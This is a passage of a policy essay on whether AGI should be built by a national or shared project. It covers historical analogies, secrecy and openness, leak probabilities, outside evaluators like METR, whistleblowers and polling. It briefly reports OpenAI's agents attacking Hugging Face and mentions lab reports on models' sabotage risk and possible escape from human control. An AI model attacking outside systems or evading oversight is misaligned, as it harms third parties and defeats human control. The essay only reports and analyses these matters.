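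CERN has lasted since 1954, when twelve European states founded it to build accelerators that none of them could afford alone. Members share the cost in proportion to the size of their economies, so one country's budget crisis cannot easily end the laboratory. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, and the work continued in its absence. A member that leaves saves a modest sum but loses its say over the best machines in the field. CERN also does no military work and publishes its results, so its members have few secrets to steal from each other.

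An AGI laboratory would have hardly any of these advantages. Belfield and Bostrom both stress that its results would be worth stealing and could change the balance of military power. CERN's annual budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs, whereas OpenAI alone spent $34 billion in 2025. No company was ever close to building a better collider, but a joint AI laboratory would have to compete with several companies from its first day unless governments shut them down.

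Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, lasted because its members made money and because the United States gave up some of its power. An American company, Comsat, held about 61 per cent of it in 1964, when it began. Other countries gained influence later, which gave them a reason to stay. Intelsat remained an intergovernmental body until 2001, when its members privatised it, and Bostrom notes that it was a listed company from 2013 to 2020. The satellites kept running under the new company, and the members kept a small treaty organisation to make sure that it went on serving poor and remote countries. That organisation had much less power than the owners.

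Intelsat never had a monopoly. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a rival network, Intersputnik, and several countries launched satellites of their own. This did little harm, since a second satellite network mostly wastes money, but a second superintelligence project could cause a disaster even if the shared one were run with perfect care.

**The Baruch Plan** was an attempt to prevent a second project. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. Under the plan, no country could veto punishment for breaking the rules, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted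 on the plan that December, and the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The quarrel was mainly about who should take the first risk, and that problem would return with AI, in some ways in a worse form. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, but as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, they would find no physical trace in a data centre of whether its chips had run a forbidden computation. In 1946, though, only one country had the bomb, and the other had good reason to catch up before signing anything. Today both the United States and China have advanced AI, and both could lose control of it. Rivals have also cooperated on verification before, as in 1988, when American and Soviet scientists jointly tested methods for measuring each other's nuclear explosions.

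These cases suggest that a national project would last as long as its country stayed frightened, but that fear would do little to keep the project committed to a purpose such as benefiting humanity. Shared projects have lasted longer and kept more of their purpose, but in fields where members had little to fear from each other. A shared AGI project would be hardest to hold together as it neared success, when each member had the most to gain by taking the technology for itself.

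### Would a national project provoke its rivals?

A country that sees a rival government racing towards superintelligence may conclude that it is about to lose its independence. Belfield thinks that if it cannot win the race, it can only accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten escalating action such as cyberattacks, blockades or even military strikes. Secrecy would not solve this problem, because a superintelligence cluster would use too much energy to hide, according to everyone Harris and Harris asked.

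Harris and Harris reply that China is already racing. They cite a one-trillion-yuan Chinese investment in AI infrastructure, which they value at $275 billion because money buys more inside China. At market exchange rates it was about half that, and the higher figure suits construction and wages better than imported equipment. They also argue that private companies provoke rivals too, since nobody can build what they describe as a superweapon without drawing a response.

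Harris and Harris's second argument is strong, because a foreign state has little reason to care whether the machine that threatens it belongs to a company or a government department. But the argument justifies only building superintelligence, and they also want the project to disrupt Chinese AI work "from day one", because they think defence alone would not be enough. A private company would not do that, so their version of the project would be more provocative than the status quo even if the race had already begun.

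A project's leaders could also misjudge their rivals' progress. Hastings-Woodhouse recounts that several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less careful. One proposal is therefore to separate the people who assess rivals from the people who build the AI, because the builders would have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

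Belfield would include allies, because a president could hardly organise a surprise attack without one of them finding out. A joint project would also have to tell its members when it was training a model, and could pass some of that information on to adversaries. Bostrom would invite the adversaries to invest. He doubts that this alone would persuade them to abandon their own projects, but thinks it might make them hurry less. Either plan might calm a rival that feared exclusion, but would do little for one that thought the United States would take control of the project in a crisis. Belfield's plan would let the United States do so, and Bostrom's would rely on its promise not to.

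Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They still want the project to develop chips that could enforce an agreement between countries that don't trust each other, and Hastings-Woodhouse recommends much the same. Work on verification is useful whether or not anyone starts a national project, and it is one of the few parts of these plans that a rival might welcome.

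### Has any government started one?

No government is publicly known to have gathered its country's AGI development into a single project. The American Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, comes closest in name. According to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), officials compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose its first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19.

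This is a programme for using AI in science, not for building superintelligence. The federal commitment of more than $5 billion is a large sum for research, but OpenAI spent that much in less than two months of 2025. The government nevertheless announces a race for "Super Intelligence" on its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, and adds, "We intend to win it." The initiatives listed there include the Genesis Mission, faster permits for data centres, exports of American technology and a competition for schools.

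For now, the label "Manhattan Project" describes an attitude to AI more than an organisation. Malmgren (2026), in *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, applied it to the president's AI policy, while Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warned that nuclear analogies were misguiding policy.

China may also have increased its control over AI developers without nationalising any. Harris and Harris cite reports from early 2025 that DeepSeek had made some employees hand in their passports, and that local governments had told headhunters not to approach its staff. Both governments seem to prefer influencing private developers to paying to replace them. The US government could take two of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days without buying any shares, so it has little reason to buy the whole company unless it decides that it needs to choose what the company builds.

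## Should the project be secret, and could it be?

The US government hid the Manhattan Project from most of Congress, and a national AI project would probably hide a lot too, as private developers already do. Some of this secrecy protects everyone, since a thief with a copy of a powerful model could do great harm. But secrecy can also hide a project's failures from the people who are supposed to oversee it.

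### What there is to hide

A project could keep at least six different things secret, and a good reason for hiding one often doesn't apply to the others.

| What a project could hide | Best reason to hide it | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Its existence | Rivals might attack it, or a government seize it | The chance to object before it succeeds |
| Its methods | Rivals could catch up, leaving the leader less time for safety | The chance to find mistakes |
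| Its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Anyone with a copy and enough chips could run the model and strip out its safeguards | The chance to study the model directly |
| Its models' capabilities | News of a breakthrough might speed up the race | Time to prepare |
| Its goals | Opponents could organise against them | A basis for deciding whether to support it |
| Its safety record | Details of a failure can help attackers | Evidence of whether it is careful |

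The case for secrecy is strongest for the model's weights, because nobody can recall a leaked copy, and weakest for the project's goals. A project that says it is working for everyone has little excuse for hiding its goals, and if people would oppose them, that is a reason to disclose them.

The project's existence is the hardest thing to hide. Hibbard doubted that an intelligent machine could stay secret for long in an open society, and the people Harris and Harris interviewed thought a superintelligence computing cluster would use too much energy to conceal.

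A project can usually report an accident without explaining how to repeat it. Since January 2026 a California law has required AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

Whether to keep capabilities secret is a harder question. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez in a 2025 interview that it matters little if a company keeps an ordinary breakthrough secret for six months, because the company or a competitor will soon put it in a product. But he thought six months of secrecy would be unacceptable if the company had fully automated AI research, because nobody outside could know what had happened in the data centre in the meantime.

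### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom (2017) gave the fullest early analysis of these trade-offs in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He uses "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing scientific ideas freely. He examines how openness would affect the control problem, which is getting an AI to do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is getting the people who control the AI to use it for the common good.

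Bostrom worries mainly about racing. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mostly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test, and nobody can start on it until the rest of the AI works. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and still be first, but one with a month's lead would have to let someone less careful overtake it. The same problem arises if safety makes an AI less effective, for example by making it run a hundred times slower.

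The best argument against secrecy is that it could let a small group monopolize AI. When OpenAI began, Elon Musk said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that a small group will take control of the future, and finds this attractive. But openness also gives powerful AI to more independent groups, which makes them harder to coordinate. If a future technology makes attack much easier than defence, one reckless group could cause a disaster.

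Openness might not spread power widely. Bostrom points out that if everyone has the algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power, usually existing governments and rich companies. If the last step is a clever idea that needs little hardware, a small group could gain the advantage by adding one insight to published work. Training a leading model now costs so much that the first case looks more likely, so publishing methods today would probably help a handful of large rivals more than the public.

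The best argument for openness seems to be that it lets outsiders help with safety. Outsiders can improve an AI's performance as well as its safety, but Bostrom suggests that safety gains more. Developers get constant feedback about whether their AI works and much less about whether it is safe, so it is easier for them to fool themselves about safety. Outsiders may also care more about safety, since they don't profit from the product. Bostrom adds that if a group is unusually altruistic, its outside helpers might instead be less conscientious than its own staff. Most projects in this field probably think they are unusually altruistic, which is a reason to be careful about applying this exception.

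Bostrom therefore treats each kind of openness separately:

- Sharing safety techniques and risk analysis seems "unambiguously good", as long as it does not give away too much else.
- Openness about goals and governance is generally welcome, because rivals who expect to benefit from a project's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it.
- Openness about capabilities has mixed effects. It helps society prepare, but it may intensify the race, and it shows a government when to take the project over.
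- Openness about code and science is fairly harmless while advanced AI is far off, and more dangerous near the end.

The last of these suggests that a project should start open and close later. But, as Bostrom saw, a project that can close whenever it likes has not really promised to share anything.

### MIRI and OpenAI close their doors

In November 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep a result private unless they decided to publish it, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI went on publishing some of its more abstract mathematical work. Staff feared that ideas for understanding AI better would also help others build it faster. Soares also wanted researchers to be able to follow a thought without worrying about whether it would be safe to publish. MIRI had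 little to sell, so commercial advantage does not explain its secrecy.

Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that he found too little evidence of what MIRI could do. The policy made that complaint harder to answer, because donors would now see even less. MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2019 brought in about $600,000, well short of its $1 million target. Secrecy may have been one reason, though the fundraiser had other problems. But in 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI its largest grant up to then, about $7.7 million over two years. MIRI could still raise money under the policy, but it depended more on a few funders who already trusted it.

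Recruits faced a similar problem. They had to choose MIRI without seeing most of its current work, and might leave years later with little to show another employer. Bostrom had noted that researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations. The policy may also have made it harder for MIRI to correct its mistakes. Jessica Taylor, who worked there until 2017, wrote in 2021 that even before the policy, staff were told not to ask each other what they were working on, in case the answer revealed that a secret project existed. By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders thought the research programme had largely failed, and other researchers had seen too little of it to learn much from the failure.

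OpenAI changed more gradually. Its founders announced in 2015 that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. But in January 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI, not that OpenAI had to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less for safety and security reasons, but to share more safety research.

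In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. It described the next model, GPT-3, in a detailed paper but sold access to it instead of releasing the weights. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data, hardware and training method, citing "the competitive landscape" and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that the earlier openness had been a mistake. OpenAI did release the weights of two less capable models in 2025.

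This is close to the path Bostrom described, and the 2016 email shows that at least two founders intended something like it from the start. Their argument was reasonable, but the public heard a simpler promise than the one the founders were making to each other. OpenAI's two reasons for secrecy, protecting its sales and keeping its methods from reckless rivals, are also hard to separate because they lead to almost exactly the same behavior. To tell which reason is motivating the company, outsiders have to look at what it does with information that has no commercial value.

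### Could the secret hold?

David Grimes, a physicist, tried to work out how long large conspiracies can last in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, published in PLOS ONE in 2016. Suppose that N people know a secret, and each has a small chance p of exposing it in any year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that they all keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does not is

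φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as the average number of leaks in a year. After t years, the chance that the secret has come out is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that came out: the PRISM surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated; and a scandal over unreliable FBI forensic evidence. The estimates ranged from about 4.1 leaks per million insiders per year, for PRISM, to about 245 per million, for the FBI case. Grimes used the PRISM estimate for the main results because it was the most favourable to the conspirators.

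For a project whose number of insiders stays the same for five years, the formula gives these chances of exposure:

| Insiders | Low leak rate | High leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

The 18 per cent comes from multiplying 10,000 insiders by 4.1 in a million, which gives about a 4 per cent chance of a leak each year, or an average of 0.2 leaks over five years. The chance of at least one leak in that time is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 per cent. For Safe Superintelligence's roughly 50 employees, the chance would be 0.1 per cent at the low rate and 6 per cent at the high one.

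The journal later corrected how the paper handled groups that shrink over time. In the original version, the total chance of exposure could fall as conspirators died, which is impossible. The correction does not affect groups of constant size. The formula also, oddly, limits φ to a maximum of 1, so even a million careless insiders would have only a 63 per cent chance of exposure in the first year. This limit makes little difference at the group sizes in the table.

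The estimates of p are a bigger problem. Grimes could study only secrets that had been exposed, so the true leak rate might be lower. But the PRISM figure counts about 30,000 people, roughly the agency's whole staff, and most probably knew nothing about the programme. If only a tenth knew about it, the rate per insider would be about ten times higher. The model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's. People who join a project to protect humanity might be unusually loyal to it, or unusually willing to expose it if they lose faith. Because the two estimates differ by a factor of sixty, the model is more useful for showing that size matters than for predicting a real project's risk of exposure.

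It also leaves out spies, who have every reason to keep a leak quiet.

The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and at the low rate Grimes's formula gives a 71 per cent chance of exposure within three years. The American public nevertheless knew nothing of the bomb until August 1945. Most of the workers didn't know what they were making, so there were far fewer real insiders. But two Los Alamos physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, though a shortage of uranium also held it back. Fuchs confessed in 1950, but the public did not learn about Hall until the 1990s, or about George Koval, a Soviet agent inside the plants that made the bomb's materials, until 2007.

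Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project well before Harry Truman did. Secrecy hid the project better from the American politicians who might have questioned it than from the foreign government most likely to copy it.

One spy could do more damage to an AI project than to the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories after stealing atomic secrets, whereas someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it. Kokotajlo reported that security staff at AI companies had told him they were "probably penetrated by the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] already" and saw their job as making theft harder. This report is second-hand and more than a year old. Rodriguez also notes that the security measures most likely to work would slow companies down relative to their competitors, so competition weakens the security that is supposed to protect the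 leader.

### Letting a few outsiders in

A project can show its secrets to a few outsiders who report their conclusions publicly, rather than publishing everything or nothing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. The company started giving staff of the non-profit METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they got company equipment and desks, while Anthropic kept the power to require redactions.

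The first big test was METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

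METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic then "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the published version. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

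Anthropic's reason is serious, and it exposes a gap in Bostrom's advice to be open about safety and closed about methods. Evidence that AI is speeding up research is evidence about safety, but it also shows rivals which methods are working. Earlier redactions had mattered less. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, with noted exceptions, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. By November, the most important evidence about risk had become some of the most valuable to competitors. Disclosure is less of a problem for the check on compute, because a rival would learn very little from a rough split between capabilities and safety.

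Outsiders learned things from METR that they would not have learned from Anthropic alone. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

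Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had hardly sped up, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting a report at all, and suggests that Congress should subpoena the rest.

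METR staff have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the companies, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. This is a good objection to the comparison with bank supervisors, whom a bank cannot dismiss. It is less convincing as a reason to expect METR to be lenient. In May METR (2026) publicly concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards.

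METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books in private because everyone knows the rules of accounting. When experts still disagree about what the evidence means, a verdict from one trusted group is a poor substitute for letting many people argue about that evidence.

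Outside evaluators also give attackers another target. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they got no sensitive information. By Grimes's estimate, six more insiders would hardly change the risk of a leak at a company with thousands of staff, so the chance that evaluators will leak is a weak reason to keep them out.

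### When insiders speak up

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to share information with them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

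The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety above its short-term interests. In the letter, they also warned that OpenAI's messages about the firings had made staff more afraid to disagree openly.

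Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a rule about confidential information by telling an evaluator something it needed to know. Outsiders cannot check, because the evidence is the information OpenAI says it is protecting. The company could reduce the damage by publishing its rules on what staff may tell evaluators. Until it does, careful employees will probably tell METR less than they are allowed to.

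OpenAI has had similar disputes before. Leopold Aschenbrenner said it fired him in 2024 partly for sharing a safety document with outside researchers. Journalists also reported that year that departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, and OpenAI dropped the threat after the reports.

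The law now gives whistleblowers some protection. The California law on safety incidents also covers employees of frontier developers who assess or manage critical safety risks. Their employers can't punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law itself. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to act, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. In the European Union, a general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Federal law lets Americans reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. Anthropic's employees gained further protection when the company listed on the stock market, because federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud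 against shareholders.

These laws have large gaps. California's list of recipients does not include private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who tells one about a danger may have less protection than one who tells the attorney general. The special protection also does not cover many engineers whose jobs don't involve safety. And a company can always say it dismissed someone for mishandling information, and a court might take years to decide whether that was true. In a classified national project, staff could take concerns to an inspector general or Congress, but might go to prison for telling a newspaper.

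*Snowdenizing UFAI*, a LessWrong forum post about unfriendly AI (UFAI), proposed instead that AI researchers pledge to fight unsafe projects, if necessary by exposing them. According to the post, most of the benefit would come from fear of leaks, which would force managers of secret projects to vet staff more carefully and work more slowly. Commenters replied that a government would hire people who had not signed, leaving fewer people in the project who cared about safety. One also thought a leak would probably just make the governments behind a project speed it up and hide it better. The first objection also applies to private companies. A developer that dismisses or avoids hiring people likely to speak up will keep its secrets longer, but it will also have fewer people willing to tell its leaders that a model is unsafe.

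## Does the public accept the attempt, and does that matter?

Most Americans oppose companies building superintelligence, which gives AI companies more to fear from whistleblowers. In late September 2026 the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered US voters about superintelligent AI, which it described as outdoing people at almost any task, from research to persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

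In other polls, up to 82 per cent of respondents opposed building superintelligence, though in some only a fifth of voters wanted a ban. Most of that difference comes from the alternative the pollster offered.

### Build it, wait, or ban it

Bryson Gillette had run a larger survey a year earlier for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, Bryson Gillette gave 2,000 US adults a description of "superhuman AI" and its possible benefits and risks, then questioned them. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

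That figure combines people who would never accept superhuman AI with people who would accept it after proof of safety. The pollster's full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that 30 per cent said "never", which leaves about 34 per cent in the second group. Another 16 per cent would let companies develop it through normal business or as quickly as possible. A project that could prove its machine safe might therefore face firm opposition from about a third of the public instead of two-thirds.

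The survey also shows how readily people agree with proposals that sound reasonable. Slow, heavily regulated development got 73 per cent support and an immediate pause got 64 per cent. Regulating AI "like software" got more support than the pause, so more than a third of respondents must have supported both that and heavy regulation, which are hard to combine.

Forced choices are more informative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a two-day survey of 1,007 likely voters, conducted through opt-in web panels in June 2026. A ban on systems more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66 to 21. Yet 82 per cent agreed with a separate statement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Someone could therefore cite this survey as showing that 82, 63 or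 21 per cent of likely voters want to stop companies from building more powerful AI, depending on which result they chose.

Independent pollsters have found a similar preference for slower development. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. A September poll by CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), Verasight asked people whether they supported temporarily pausing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. Two-thirds did, perhaps because the question described the pause as temporary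 and attributed the idea to "some experts".

British opinion looks similar. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, and 60 per cent favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. Eighty-seven per cent wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
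|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | Outlawing smarter-than-human AI | 60% in favour |
| Verasight | 1,509 US adults, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause until regulation is stronger | 67% in favour, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | When anyone should develop superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% once proven safe, 16% normally or as fast as possible |
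| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | A ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | A ban or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Bryson Gillette, reported by Mousicos | 1,000 registered US voters, September 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

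Very few people in any of these surveys want companies to develop AI as fast as they can. Most seem to want binding rules, and to prefer a ban to no regulation at all. In a nationally representative survey of 1,330 US adults, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll in which eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

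A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 per cent of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed the companies down. This should help a careful project, since it is close to what Amodei now asks Congress for. But 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies, so the public will probably give little weight to a developer's claim that its superintelligence is friendly.

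Americans are also unusually worried about AI, so their answers are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, against 16 per cent of South Koreans. The question did not mention superintelligence, but the results suggest that a project could find a more accepting public by moving to another country.

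### How many people vote on it?

An opinion that is easy to express may have little effect on what people do. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in May and June 2026, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 25 per cent of voters think extinction is likely and still don't rank AI as an important issue. These voters may doubt that their vote could change anything, or they may not mean "likely" in the way a forecaster would.

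The midterm elections of November 2026 were a better test, though mostly of opinion about data centres. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that 1 per cent of voters gave AI as the main reason for their vote, fewer than chose any other option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In an NBC News poll before the election, 3 per cent considered AI data centres the country's most important issue. But *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in exit polls called data centres a major factor in their decision.

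These results are compatible because an issue can influence many voters even if few rank it first. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that voters' main worry about data centres was electricity prices, and that many more people named the cost of living as their top concern. Some anger about AI may therefore show up as anger about bills.

The results for candidates are harder to interpret. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published had records favourable to AI. That could simply reflect a bad year for Republicans, who support data centres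 much more than Democrats do. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because their opponents had turned against data centres too.

None of this was a vote on superintelligence. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some asked why the country needed more of them when their phones and films already worked. A company could answer those complaints by paying for its own power plants and hiring more locals, and still build a superintelligence that most of the same voters oppose.

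### The campaign for a ban

The Future of Life Institute tried to turn this unease into a demand with its Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year.

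A hundred thousand signatures is small for an online petition, but the range of signatories matters more. Politicians can't easily dismiss a demand as partisan when both Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, support it. The second condition is unusual because it would keep the ban in place until the public agreed to a machine, even if scientists already agreed it was safe. The statement does not say how to measure public buy-in, and the surveys above show that the result would depend heavily on who wrote the question.

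By August 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 400 legislators in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and it counted over 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters, according to its *Superintelligent AI*. This is impressive for a small group, though the British supporters are fewer than a tenth of Parliament's members. The statement they signed asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which is weaker than the ban ControlAI wants. ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot".

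### A story that serves its tellers?

Some critics object to the idea of superintelligence itself. In *The Politics of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argued that the idea works as a political story. It makes a choice by a few companies look inevitable, and it makes those companies look like the only ones qualified to manage it. Meanwhile the public pays less attention to harm that AI already does, such as surveillance and unfair automated decisions. On this view, even a warning about extinction can help a developer, because it implies that the product is enormously powerful.

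In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 per cent of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent worried more about autonomous agents. A project that talks only about keeping its AI under control does not address the first group's worry about what the people in control will do with it.

But a story can be true even if it benefits the people who tell it. MIRI has no product to advertise, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face regardless of who gained from predicting such things. The story has also hurt the companies with voters, which makes it a strange choice if they were trying to win consent. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the webinar Mills covered that technology executives had warned the public about lost jobs without explaining how AI would help ordinary people.

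Supporters of building superintelligence have a serious moral argument. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. If so, each year of delay would mean the deaths of people whom earlier cures would have saved. The investor Marc Andreessen went further, writing in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023 that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. Others fear that a pause would let China take the lead.

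The argument about cures depends on the superintelligence being safe. Still, waiting would delay any cures, a drawback that pollsters seldom mention when they ask about a pause. The public already accepts much of the argument. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 67 per cent thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 per cent thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. Those who knew most about current AI were more impressed by several of the benefits and much more worried about the risks. Teaching people more about AI might therefore increase the demand for caution.

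### How disapproval could stop a project

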